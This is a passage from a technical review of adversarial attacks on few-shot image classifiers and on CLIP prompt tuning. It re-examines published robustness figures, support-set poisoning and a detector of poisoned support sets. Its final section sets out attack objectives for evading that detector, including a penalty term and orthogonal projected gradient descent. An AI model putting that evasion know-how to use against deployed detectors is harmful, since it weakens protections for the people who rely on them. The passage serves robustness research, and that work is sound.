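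The figures also vary in ways that are unexplained. When Goldblum and colleagues gave direct PGD 20 random restarts on CIFAR-FS, the third version scored 46.57%, higher than the 44.80% in the table, although restarts can only lower the score on a given set of images. The two runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their tasks. Differences of one or two points between these tests therefore mean little, even with a standard error below 0.13 points, but a gap of 15 points is still meaningful.

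The replay ranked the three versions correctly but exaggerated the advantage of adversarial querying, which led ordinary adversarial training by 18 points under replay and by 11 under direct attack. The source network may be the reason, since the ResNet-12, like the second version of R2-D2, had learned its features through ordinary adversarial training. If the two networks had similar gradients, the replayed images would work better against the second version than against the third. Images made on a network trained by adversarial querying might have reduced or reversed the lead.

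The choice of source favoured the attacker in another respect. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) report in *Defense That Attacks* that attacks made on adversarially trained networks transfer better than attacks made on standard ones. They studied ordinary image classifiers, but if the same is true of few-shot ones, it would help to explain why the replay defeated the undefended R2-D2 completely. Images made on a standard network might have produced larger gaps than 9 and 15 points.

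Goldblum and colleagues included the replay mainly to check for gradient masking, and it works well for that. It would have been a sign of masking if the replayed images had done more harm than direct PGD, but they did less.

### What a replayed attack measures

A replay simulates an attacker who has no access to the classifier and must prepare the images on a substitute. Oldewage and colleagues believe that attackers will rarely have access to a model's internal workings, and that poor transfer prevents the use of ASP in real life. Their results support the claim about transfer for an attacker who has no information about the network and controls at most half the support set.

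Even for attackers without the weights of the network under attack, one replay gives only an upper limit on its accuracy, because they can choose a better substitute network. Relabelling doubled the effect of ASP, and altering the whole support set made the difference between the networks matter much less. Neither step needs the target's weights. A replay from one arbitrary source network measures how well attack images made on that network transfer, and an attacker who can try several sources will do at least as well.

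No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have both replayed support attacks between few-shot classifiers and run them afresh on each, which would supply the missing control. There is much more research on transfer in general. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, lists face recognition, object detection, segmentation and image retrieval among the vision tasks studied. It also concludes that methods for improving transfer differ between fields, which is a reason for caution in applying results on ordinary classifiers to poisoned support sets.

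However good the source network is, a replay cannot estimate the worst case, because an attacker with the weights can do at least as well by attacking the classifier directly. How much this matters depends on who can get the weights. A company that trains its own feature network and keeps it private may reasonably care most about attackers who do not have the weights. But anyone can download CLIP's weights, so an attacker who knows the feature network is a normal threat to a few-shot classifier built on CLIP, and a replay does not test the classifier against such an attacker.

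## Defences under the standard test and under stronger ones

Running an attack directly on a defended classifier avoids the main weakness of replayed images, because the attack follows that classifier's own gradients. Most published results on few-shot defences come from direct attacks, but these are nearly always stock attacks, usually PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255.

### What designers have tried against their own defences

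Most of the defences are forms of adversarial training. *Adversarial Meta-Learning* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the earliest, ADML, which trains MAML on clean and altered images, using both to fine-tune on a support set and to update the starting weights. Two methods from 2019, adversarial querying (AQ) from Goldblum and colleagues and MDAT from Li and colleagues, alter only the query images. *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a robust MAML that resembles AQ but also trains on clean queries.

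The other two do not use meta-learning. *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* (Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2022) adversarially trains one network on all the training classes at once, freezes it, and assigns each query to the nearest class average. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adapts CLIP with a method called ER-APT. The table also includes two defences that Goldblum and colleagues tested for comparison, both of which clean up an image before an ordinary R2-D2 classifies it.

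| Defence | Direct attacks in the tests | Largest budget, in 255ths | Did gradients pass through the whole defence? | Attack designed against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADML, as re-tested in the AQ paper | PGD, 20 steps | 8 | Yes | None |
| MDAT | FGSM, 1 step; PGD, about 1 to 3 steps | 2.55 | Yes | None |
| AQ | PGD, 20 steps, also with 20 restarts; two other stock attacks | 8 | Yes | None |
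| Robust MAML | PGD, 10 steps | 2 in the main mini-ImageNet tests, 8 on CIFAR-FS | Yes | None |
| Calibrated centroids | PGD, 20 to 200 steps | 8, and up to 128 in one check | Not stated for a square-root step | None |
| DefenseGAN and super-resolution | PGD, 20 steps | 8 | Not stated | None |
| ER-APT | PGD, 100 steps; AutoAttack | 1 | Yes | AutoAttack, a standard suite |

The defences marked "yes" in the table are forms of adversarial training, so ordinary PGD already computes its gradient through the whole defence. The lack of a tailored attack is therefore a more serious gap for the centroid method and the two clean-up defences, which add steps that can distort the gradient.

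"PGD" can also refer to very different attacks. Li and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of $255\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25 \times 255\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the budget. This gives about three steps for their largest budget, 0.01, and one for their smallest, 0.003. Each step is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so one step reaches the limit at the smallest budget. The attack is then almost the same as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign.

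At the larger budget, the undefended version of Li and colleagues' classifier kept 5.57% accuracy on 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet under FGSM, which takes a single step, but only 0.80% under PGD, which takes several. MDAT scored 37.34% under FGSM and 32.44% under PGD, but Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each attack and tested it only against that attack. Because they did not run PGD on the FGSM-trained model, it is unclear whether that model had learned to withstand only single-step attacks.

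The experiments on robust MAML partly fill this gap. Wang and colleagues trained one version with FGSM and another with 10-step PGD, then tested both with 10-step PGD at 2/255. The two versions scored 23.04% and 22.9% respectively, so training with FGSM, which needs less computation, did not lower the score, at least at that small perturbation budget.

Li and colleagues rank defences by a combined score that gives clean accuracy four fifths of the weight. MDAT's combined score under FGSM is 57.97%. If a better attack cut its robust accuracy from 37.34% to 20%, the combined score would still be about 46%, so a ranking by this score does not readily show that a test was weak.

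### How 20 steps at 8/255 became the usual test

Goldblum and colleagues took the attack's budget, step size of 2/255 and 20 steps from work by Madry and colleagues on ordinary image classifiers. The attack reduced the accuracy of the undefended ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet to 0.00% on 5-shot mini-ImageNet, and did the same on CIFAR-FS and with a single support image per class. MetaOptNet did no better than the other two, despite its wide margins.

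Subramanya and Pirsiavash then adopted the same settings to compare their method with AQ. Wang and colleagues used an attack budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-FS but only 2/255 on mini-ImageNet. With MAML as the learner and one support image per class, they report 24.9% for AQ on mini-ImageNet, while Goldblum and colleagues report 17.9%. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker a quarter of the budget that Goldblum and colleagues did, and the networks may also have differed.

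Even an identical budget does not make published scores comparable. Three papers give a robust accuracy for AQ on 5-way 5-shot CIFAR-FS at 8/255:

| Who ran AQ | Learner or network | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | R2-D2 | 69.25% | 44.80% |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | ResNet18 | 64.98% | 34.24% |
| Wang and colleagues | MAML, four-layer network | 52.32% | 33.96% |

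The calibrated-centroid method scored 39.13% on this benchmark, beating the AQ model that Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained but not the original AQ model. Their comparison is fair in that both methods used the same ResNet18, but it does not show that their method is more robust than AQ when the best available version of each is used.

A constant answer scores 20% in a 5-way task, a baseline that few of the papers discuss. In the standard test on 1-shot mini-ImageNet, AQ scored 17.69% with ProtoNet, 18.37% with MetaOptNet and 20.59% with R2-D2. These classifiers are useful on clean images, but in the worst case an attacker can make them perform no better than a constant answer. The 5-shot scores, from about 28% to 32%, are above the baseline.

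### ADML under a stronger attack

Yin and colleagues claimed that ADML was robust to adversarial images and achieved the best results of its time, while a simpler combination of MAML and adversarial training did not work well. Goldblum and colleagues objected that the test used only a weak attacker. Subramanya and Pirsiavash said that ADML relied on FGSM.

Goldblum and colleagues therefore wrote their own implementation of ADML and attacked it with 20-step PGD at 8/255. On 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet, it classified 47.75% of clean images and 18.49% of attacked images correctly, compared with 60.25% and 0.03% for an undefended MAML. ADML clearly changed how the network responded to attack, but its robust accuracy was still below the 20% it would have scored by always giving the same answer, which is hard to reconcile with the original claim. The re-test used new code as well as a new attack,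 so a poorer implementation could explain part of the low score.

The choice of dataset matters as much. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, ADML kept 94.19% accuracy under the same attack, but even the undefended MAML kept 82.28%. A change of 8/255 probably does little to a dark pen stroke on a white background. Omniglot is therefore a poor dataset for comparing defences, even with a strong attack.

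### Adversarial querying and the effect of restarts

In each practice task, AQ lets the network adapt to a clean support set, then attacks the query images and trains the network on the altered queries alone. AQ therefore trains the network to produce robust classifiers from clean support images, the same ability the standard test measures.

The extra attacks make training slower. On four graphics cards, training R2-D2 for 60 rounds took about 11 hours with AQ and 4 without it. MetaOptNet took about 93 hours with AQ and 20 without it.

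Goldblum and colleagues looked for ways to get the same protection with less computation. They fine-tuned an ordinary MAML model on attacked support images at test time, but this raised its robust accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet from 0.03% to only 1.55%. Making the last stage robust does little when an attacker can still change the features at will. They also added layers to R2-D2 to remove noise from its features. Together with AQ, these layers gave 31.14%, slightly less than the 31.52% of AQ alone.

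Restarting PGD from 20 random points is one of the simplest ways to strengthen it. The table shows how this affected robust accuracy on 5-shot tasks for AQ and for an R2-D2 model whose features came from ordinary adversarial training.

| Training of R2-D2 | Mini-ImageNet, one start | 20 restarts | CIFAR-FS, one start | 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ | 31.52% | 30.31% | 44.80% | 46.57% |
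| Ordinary adversarial training | 25.33% | 19.75% | 33.33% | 33.17% |

On mini-ImageNet, the restarts lowered AQ's robust accuracy by about one point and the other version's by nearly six. The standard test therefore overstated the robustness of two closely related defences by quite different amounts. It ranked them in the right order, but showed AQ leading by 6 points, compared with almost 11 under the stronger attack.

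AQ's reported accuracy on CIFAR-FS is 1.77 points higher with restarts, but restarts cannot raise accuracy on the same model and images. Goldblum and colleagues do not explain the rise.

The random choice of tasks is unlikely to have caused the rise. The published standard error of 0.13 points was calculated as if the 150,000 images were independent, but images from the same task share a support set, so the real uncertainty is larger. Subramanya and Pirsiavash give a 95% interval of ±0.65 points for their own AQ model on CIFAR-FS over 1,000 tasks. If Goldblum and colleagues used 75 queries per task, they ran 2,000 tasks, and with similar variation between tasks, two separate runs should differ by more than about 0.65 points only one time in twenty. A programming mistake that kept only the last restart would not explain the rise either, because the score would have stayed near 44.80%. The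 most likely explanation is that the two tests used separately trained copies of the model or different attack settings.

The same tests contain another odd result. AQ scored exactly 14.45% on both datasets under DeepFool, an attack not limited to the 8/255 budget. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely. It would be unwise to rely much on the CIFAR-FS restart figure in either direction.

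The other stock attack, a multi-step version of FGSM with momentum, left AQ with 53.46% accuracy on CIFAR-FS, almost 9 points more than plain PGD did. On mini-ImageNet the two results were within half a point of each other, so choosing the momentum attack as the standard would have misled a tester only on CIFAR-FS.

None of these attacks uses the loss that Croce and Hein recommend. Goldblum and colleagues conclude from their results that R2-D2's ridge regression may be better for robustness than MetaOptNet's support vector machine. With AQ, R2-D2 led MetaOptNet by 3.4 points on mini-ImageNet and by 1.0 on CIFAR-FS. The two learners compute their scores differently, so an attack using cross-entropy may work better against one than the other, and a better loss could shrink or reverse these leads.

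### Cleaning the image first

A defence that removes the attacker's changes before classification would not require retraining the network. DefenseGAN tries to do this with a generator, a network that has learned to produce realistic images. It searches the generator's possible outputs for the image closest to the query and classifies that image instead. The super-resolution defence removes noise from the query with a mathematical filter and then uses a second network to restore the detail.

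Goldblum and colleagues tested both on 5-shot CIFAR-FS with an ordinary R2-D2.

| Defence | Clean | 20-step PGD | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.81% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Super-resolution | 35.15% | 23.00% | 65% |
| DefenseGAN | 35.15% | 28.05% | 80% |
| AQ | 69.25% | 44.80% | 65% |

Goldblum and colleagues do not say whether PGD followed gradients through DefenseGAN's clean-up step. If it did not, PGD altered the images to fool R2-D2 alone, the cleaning may have removed those changes, and the 28.05% describes an attack that ignored the defence. If it did, the attacker had to compute gradients through DefenseGAN's long inner search, where they can easily become useless. Either way, there is no reason to think that 28.05% is close to the worst case. The paper also cites attacks that had already badly weakened DefenseGAN on ordinary classifiers.

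An adaptive attacker could limit the search to images that DefenseGAN's generator can produce, and could use BPDA's substitute gradients against the super-resolution defence. Goldblum and colleagues report neither attack.

Goldblum and colleagues' conclusion that AQ is better probably still holds, because the weakness in the test favoured the clean-up defences. Both already lose more than half of the clean accuracy, although the generator and the super-resolution network were trained on all the classes of CIFAR-100, including those the few-shot classifier had never seen. A stronger attack on the clean-up step could only make them look worse. The last column of the table, which gives the share of accuracy kept, is more misleading. It makes DefenseGAN appear to be the most stable defence of all, as would be expected if the attack missed the defence. Both defences also have the same clean accuracy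 to the second decimal, which is odd and may again be a copying error.

### The calibrated-centroid method

Subramanya and Pirsiavash question whether robust few-shot classifiers need meta-learning at all. Their network learns by ordinary adversarial training and then stays fixed. With one support image, the average for a new class is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{3}(z + b_1 + b_2)$$

where $z$ holds the features of the support image and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the averages of the two training classes nearest to it. The idea is that a single photograph of a wolf may be untypical, and that mixing in similar classes such as dogs gives a better estimate of where wolves lie. With five support images, the method repeats this for each and averages the results. A query goes to the class whose average points in the direction most similar to its own features.

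On 5-shot mini-ImageNet with a ResNet18, the centroid method scored 33.41% under 20-step PGD, and AQ scored 32.18%. On CUB, the centroid method scored 44.33% and AQ scored 37.10%. On much larger networks called DenseNets, AQ fell below 18% while the centroid method stayed above 32%. AQ did better in one case, the 1-shot test on a wide ResNet, by 0.9 points.

The disagreement over meta-learning depends partly on how well each team trained the simpler baseline. For ordinary adversarial training followed by a new last layer, Goldblum and colleagues report 25.33% on 5-shot mini-ImageNet, using R2-D2. Subramanya and Pirsiavash obtained 27.96% with a ResNet18, and 30.63% when they also averaged the network's weights during training. Wang and colleagues report 19.02% for a similar baseline on 1-shot tasks at 2/255, where Subramanya and Pirsiavash report 28.76% with the same type of small network.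 All these results are under PGD, so the gaps come from training rather than the attack. They are larger than most of the leads the papers claim for their own methods.

Two features of the centroid method make stock PGD a doubtful test of it. The first is that the method takes the square root of every feature before comparing directions. Subramanya and Pirsiavash call this preprocessing and do not say whether the attack's gradients passed through it. The derivative of a square root is

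$$\frac{d\sqrt{z}}{dz} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{z}}$$

which grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. Take one feature at 0.0001 and another at 1. The derivatives are 50 and 0.5, so PGD gives the first feature a hundred times the weight of the second. But if the attacker wants to lower these features, the first square root can fall by only 0.01 before it reaches zero, while the second can fall by up to 1. When a pixel affects the two features in opposite ways, PGD will choose the direction that suits the first, although there is far more to gain from the second. A feature at exactly zero has an infinite derivative, which can make the computed gradient meaningless.

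The second difficulty is that the scores are cosine similarities, which range only from −1 to 1. Suppose the true class has a similarity of 0.9, its closest rival 0.8 and the other three classes 0.3 each. If the attacker uses these scores unscaled in the cross-entropy loss, the classifier's probabilities are about 28% for the true class, 25% for the rival and 15% for each of the others. About 65% of the upward push in the gradient then goes to the three classes that have little chance of winning, although the attacker only needs to raise the rival by slightly more than 0.1 relative to the true class. Multiplying the scores by a constant would concentrate the attack on the rival, but Subramanya and Pirsiavash mention no such constant.

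An attack designed for this classifier would target one rival class at a time, use the difference between two similarities as its loss, and cap the derivative of the square root. None of this is difficult, and their code is public. They did not report results from such an attack or from Croce and Hein's AutoAttack suite.

They did run two checks. In the first, 5-shot accuracy stayed between 38.2% and 38.8% with 20, 40, 100 and 200 steps. The attack had therefore stopped making progress, which would be expected with either a robust classifier or one with a misleading gradient. The toy classifier that rounds its features would pass this check easily. The second check is more informative. Accuracy fell to zero as they raised the budget from 8/255 to 128/255, so the gradients are not useless. They could still be poor enough that the attack at 8/255 lowers accuracy by several points less than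 it would with better gradients.

A variant of the method also gives a lower limit on accuracy under attack. Subramanya and Pirsiavash replaced PGD in training with interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each feature could take if every pixel moved anywhere within the budget. If the true class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no query attack within the budget can change the label. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS at 8/255, this variant scored 37.72% on clean images and 28.12% under 20-step PGD, with a verified accuracy of 23.25%.

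True robust accuracy must therefore lie between 23.25% and 28.12%, so stock PGD overstated it by at most 4.87 points. For the version with a fitted last layer, the limit is similar, at 4.98 points. No other result in these papers gives an upper limit on the error. These limits apply only to a network trained to make such bounds tight, so they don't show how far PGD overstates the robust accuracy of AQ. The guarantee is also of little practical use, because a classifier that always gave the same answer would have a verified accuracy of 20%.

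### Prompt-tuned versions of CLIP

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of short texts such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning keeps CLIP's weights fixed and learns a few extra inputs, which are added to the words of the text, the patches of the image, or both. It needs few labelled images. Jia and colleagues used 16 per class on eleven datasets, from aircraft to satellite photographs, and tested each classifier on all the classes of a dataset at once instead of five.

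They also re-tested several earlier methods with 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255. The average results over the eleven datasets depend heavily on what the defence can change.

| Method | What it learns | Clean | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | Nothing | 61.91% | 4.26% |
| AdvPT | Text inputs | 36.89% | 2.04% |
| APT | Text inputs | 60.73% | 6.42% |
| C-AVP | Image inputs | 33.59% | 14.28% |
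| AdvMaPLe | Both | 64.24% | 32.98% |

AdvPT first alters images to fool CLIP's image encoder and then adjusts the text inputs to match the altered images' features. This may help with those images, but an attacker who runs PGD on the finished classifier can find new ones. AdvPT scored lower than CLIP with no defence, and APT did only slightly better. Neither method changes the image encoder's output, so the attacker can still move an image's features as far as before. A competing team produced these results and may not have found the best settings for each method, but a score of 2% is so low that better settings are unlikely to change the conclusion.

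Jia and colleagues' own method, ER-APT, trains on a more varied set of altered images. It keeps nine versions of each image. After each gradient step, it selects the three with the highest loss, adds small random changes to them, and blends pairs of them into new ones. Training takes about 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as with Zhou and colleagues' FAP, the strongest earlier method. Under 100-step PGD, ER-APT beat FAP by 1.61 points on average.

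The AutoAttack results may not be the stronger test that the other few-shot defences lack, because one of them conflicts with a PGD result. Under AutoAttack, ER-APT averaged 40.74% and FAP 37.45%, and ER-APT led on ten of the eleven datasets. But on ImageNet, FAP scored 41.87% under AutoAttack and only 22.90% under 100-step PGD, with the same clean accuracy and apparently the same budget. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD and counts a defence as failing on an image if any of its attacks succeeds, so FAP's accuracy should not be 19 points higher under AutoAttack.

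Jia and colleagues do not mention this discrepancy when they discuss the results. The columns of the AutoAttack table might be in the wrong order, or the attack might have received images on the wrong scale, in which case its real budget would have been smaller than 1/255. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the AutoAttack scores are weak evidence both for ER-APT's robustness and for its lead. A large part of that lead also comes from one dataset of human actions, where ER-APT was ahead by 14 points. Without that dataset, the average lead falls from 3.3 points to 2.2.

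Jia and colleagues argue that defences trained on one kind of attack may fail against diverse or adaptive ones. AutoAttack is diverse, but it is the same for every defence, so it does not support the claim about adaptive attacks. Supporting that claim would require an attack designed against prompt tuning.

### Adversarial training against support attacks

Li, Goldblum, Wang, Subramanya and their colleagues tested their defences only on altered query images. Those tests don't show whether adversarial training can also protect against a poisoned support set, as Oldewage and colleagues claim their own version does.

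Adversarial training should give some protection because it makes a network's features move less when pixels change. In the toy ProtoNet, ASP moved both prototypes by 1.1 and shifted the boundary from 2 to 0.9, past the query at 1. If training had halved the distance a permitted change can move a feature, the boundary would have stopped at 1.45 and the classifier would still have labelled the query correctly.

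Goldblum and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from experiments with MAML on 5-shot mini-ImageNet. They fine-tuned several versions of MAML on correctly labelled support images altered by 7-step PGD, then measured accuracy on clean queries. They meant this as a defence, but it resembles the swap attack, which also puts altered images with correct labels into the support set.

| Version of MAML | Clean queries, clean support set | Clean queries, altered support set |
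|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 60.25% | 32.45% |
| ADML | 47.75% | 47.27% |
| AQ | 33.45% | 33.03% |
| AQ with altered support images in training | 29.98% | 30.44% |

Altering the support images lowered the undefended model's accuracy by almost 28 points but barely changed that of the adversarially trained models. AQ had little accuracy to lose, but ADML started at almost 48% and also held steady. Unlike ADML, AQ was not trained on altered support images, so its result suggests that some protection carries over from query images to support images.

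This is far from a test against ASP. PGD altered each image here only to raise the loss on that image, whereas ASP alters images to raise the loss on others. PGD also made new altered images as fine-tuning went on. A proper test would run ASP on AQ and ADML with the same budget and share of altered images as on the undefended model.

The centroid method shows why such a test may need an attack designed for the defence. Only a third of each class average comes from the support image, so if the two neighbouring training classes stay the same, moving the support features by 1.1 moves the average by about 0.37. An attacker could do more by changing which training classes count as neighbours, which would replace two thirds of the average at once. But the choice of neighbours changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so stock ASP would follow the gradient of the small effect and might never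 find the large one.

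## A detector of poisoned support sets

A user who cannot make a classifier resist poisoned support images might still be able to spot them and refuse to learn from them. Tan and colleagues designed the class-targeted support attack and also built a detector for it. The detector did very well in their tests, but they did not test it against attacks designed to evade it.

### How the detector works

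The detector checks one class at a time. Suppose the class has five support images. The detector sets one aside at random. The few-shot classifier learns the class from the other four and scores the held-out image as if it were a query. A filter then changes the four images slightly, for example by smoothing them. The classifier learns the class again from the filtered versions and rescores the held-out image. If the two sets of scores differ by more than a threshold $T$, the detector flags the support set as poisoned.

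If $x_i$ is the held-out image, $S_{-i}$ the other four, $r$ the filter and $z$ the list of scores that the classifier gives to the classes, the detector computes

$$U_i = \big\|\, z(r(S_{-i}),\, x_i) - z(S_{-i},\, x_i) \,\big\|_1$$

The double bars mean that it adds up the absolute differences over all the classes.

The method relies on what Tan and colleagues call self-similarity. Images that PGD has altered together are easy to classify from one another. On mini-ImageNet, ProtoNet labelled a held-out altered image correctly 99.9% of the time when it learned from the other altered images, compared with 67.9% when all the images were clean. The Cross-Attention Network (CAN) scored 100% and 78.3%. Presumably PGD had moved all five images to the same wrong region of the feature space, where they lie close together and far from real queries. A user who checked the support set by classifying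 its images against each other would find nothing wrong. Filtering should disrupt this self-similarity if it removes the fine pixel patterns the attack depends on.

In the toy ProtoNet with prototypes at 0 and 4, suppose four clean images average 0 and the held-out image lies at 0.3. Filtering moves the average to 0.1, so the held-out image's squared distance to its class falls from 0.09 to 0.04 and $U$ is 0.05. Suppose an attacker then moves all five images left by 1.1, which puts the average at −1.1 and the held-out image at −0.8. If the filter undoes most of this and returns the average to −0.1, the squared distance rises from 0.09 to 0.49 and $U$ is 0.40. A threshold of 0.2 separates the two cases. The attacked held-out image keeps its label after filtering because the other prototype is 4.8 away, so a detector that compared only labels would miss this attack.

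### The filters

A good filter changes poisoned images a lot and clean images very little, as the classifier sees them. Tan and colleagues had most success with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Their first version learned only to reproduce pixels. It detected attacks poorly, because it did not preserve the features that the classifier relies on. They then trained it further with a loss that also compares features:

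$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(0.01\,\frac{\|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|_2^2}{\sqrt{d_x}} + \frac{\|h(x_i)-h(\hat{x}_i)\|_2^2}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction of image $x_i$, $h$ is the classifier's feature network, and $d_x$ and $d_h$ are the numbers of values in an image and in its features. The weight of 0.01 lets the pixels differ a little from the original as long as the features stay close. Adding a third term that compared the class scores made detection slightly worse on RelationNet.

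Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on clean images of the training classes, so they call the method "attack-agnostic". The term does not mean that the detector stops every attack.

They compared the autoencoder with four simpler filters. The median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 neighbourhood. Total variation minimisation rebuilds randomly chosen pixels so that they differ less from their neighbours. Bit reduction rounds brightness from 256 levels to 64. The fourth filter adds random noise.

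### Results against attacks on the classifier

Tan and colleagues tested RelationNet and CAN in their first study and added ProtoNet in the second. All tasks were 5-way 5-shot, from mini-ImageNet or CUB, and the attacker altered all five images of the target class. They used PGD at the same three budgets as before, with 12/255 as the main one, and their smallest-change attack, a variant of Carlini and Wagner's. In the main version of the variant, a wrong class had to win by a margin of 0.1, while in the weaker versions any margin was enough.

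They measure the detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned set scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the lowest and highest values for each classifier across both datasets and both attacks at their main strengths.

| Filter | RelationNet | CAN | ProtoNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.974–0.999 | 0.988–0.999 | 0.942–0.999 |
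| Median filter | 0.899–0.998 | 0.963–0.995 | 0.929–0.998 |
| Total variation | 0.520–0.813 | 0.938–0.983 | 0.928–0.999 |
| Noise | 0.455–0.779 | 0.007–0.868 | 0.885–0.998 |
| Bit reduction | 0.297–0.518 | 0.938–0.999 | 0.057–0.422 |

The autoencoder was the best filter overall and did well against the weaker attacks. The median filter performed almost as well, although it needs no training. Two general methods for spotting unusual images worked only in some cases.

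Noise and bit reduction are too erratic to use. An AUROC near zero means that the detector ranks clean sets as more suspicious than poisoned ones, because the poisoned sets change less under the filter. Tan and colleagues noticed this with bit reduction and reversed its rule to flag low scores. But no single rule suits every classifier. Reversing a rule raises an AUROC of 0.057 to 0.943, but it also lowers one of 0.938 to 0.062.

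They also tried a detector that ignores the scores and counts how often the held-out image gets a wrong label after filtering. It did worse, but it gives some idea of how each filter affects the images. With the autoencoder, it still reached an AUROC of at least 0.903 on PGD images for ProtoNet and CAN, so the filter often broke the agreement between the altered images. With the median filter and ProtoNet, its AUROC was 0.000, because the altered images still got wrong labels less often than clean images did after filtering. The median filter's good results for ProtoNet must therefore come from changes in the size of the scores that leave the labels the same.

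Detection got worse when the attacker altered only one of the five images, a case Tan and colleagues tested only on CAN. If the detector holds out the altered image, the filter receives only clean images, and if it holds out a clean one, the three other clean images dilute the effect of the altered one. Tan and colleagues suggest averaging the score over several choices of held-out image. They expect results for two, three or four altered images to fall between those for one and five, but did not test this.

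### From AUROC to false alarms

Using the detector requires choosing a threshold, but AUROC averages over all thresholds. In their first study, Tan and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from clean support sets, for example so that 5% of them exceed it. At that threshold, a detector with an AUROC of 0.942 could miss every poisoned set, because they could all score higher than 94% of the clean sets and lower than the rest. This is unlikely, but reporting the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate would have ruled it out. An AUROC of 0.999 is much more reassuring, since it implies that the detector catches at least 97% of the poisoned sets at that threshold.

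Even a 5% false alarm rate is high, because a 5-way task has five classes to check. If false alarms occur independently, about 23% of clean tasks will produce at least one. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at 1% false alarms, which would still produce a false alarm in about 5% of clean 5-way tasks.

### Attacks that ignore the detector

The attacker in these tests has white-box access to the classifier, but the loss in both attacks rewards only wrong labels and does not penalise a high $U$. The attacks are therefore fixed with respect to the detector, although Tan and colleagues designed them carefully for few-shot classifiers.

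Varying the strength of such an attack doesn't make up for this. Larger changes usually do more harm to the classifier and are also easier to notice. The autoencoder detected the Carlini–Wagner variant less well than PGD in five of the six combinations of classifier and dataset, and equally well in the sixth.

The difference can be much greater for ordinary classifiers. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) attacked an undefended network and then checked how many of the altered images a simple detector missed. The detector splits the network's internal signals into frequencies and learns to tell attacked images from clean ones. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 in per cent.

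| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Fooled it and escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100.0 | 0.3 |
| PGD | 99.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepFool | 100.0 | 47.0 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100.0 | 40.7 |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 94.4 | 15.1 |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 56.4 | 18.8 |

The detector stopped almost every attack from AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard suite, at the usual budget. But DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change that works, got past it nearly half the time, so a test with AutoAttack alone would have overstated the detector's effectiveness. These two are also fixed attacks, so an attack designed against the detector might do better still.

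The detector is even weaker than the table suggests. Lorenz and colleagues also report the F1 score, which depends on false alarms as well as misses. If they used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the F1 scores imply false-alarm rates of about 6% for AutoAttack, 50% for DeepFool and 58% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which would put the detector close to chance on the last two.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong and that its results may not carry over to practical uses. This is a fair criticism of using AutoAttack to test a system with a detector, but it is less convincing when applied to AutoAttack's usual purpose, which is to test whether a classifier without a detector makes mistakes within a given budget. That test does not require the changes to be hidden or to be smaller than the budget allows.

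### The missing test

Neither of Tan and colleagues' papers reports an attack that tries to keep $U$ low. Such an attack would keep their class-targeted objective and add a penalty for a suspicious support set. In general terms, it would look for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{x^* \in Q^t} L\big(f_{(S^t+\delta)\,\cup\,S^{-t}};\, x^*,\, t\big) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max\big(U_i - T,\; 0\big)\Big]$$

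where the average runs over random tasks, as before, and $U_i$ is the detector's score for the altered support set when it holds out image $i$. The penalty is zero once a score falls below the threshold, so the attack gains nothing by making the set look cleaner than it has to.

The sum over $i$ matters because the detector chooses the held-out image at random. Carlini and Wagner faced a similar problem with a detector that runs a classifier 30 times, randomly switching off parts of it, and flags images whose predictions vary. They first combined the classifier and detector into a single function and attacked that, as they had done with Gong's detector, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then averaged the loss over many random versions of the network, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. An attack that takes the detector into account can therefore still make it look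 more robust than it is if the loss is poorly chosen.

The weight $\lambda$ is hard to set, and Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that the right value may even differ between the start and the end of the search. They avoid $\lambda$ altogether. At each step their attack works only on the aim it has not yet achieved. In one version it also removes the part of the step that would affect the other aim. If $g_1$ is the gradient for the current aim and $g_2$ the gradient for the other, the step follows

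$$g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2$$

Neither version was best against every detector they tried, and they advise against using the method without first studying the defence.

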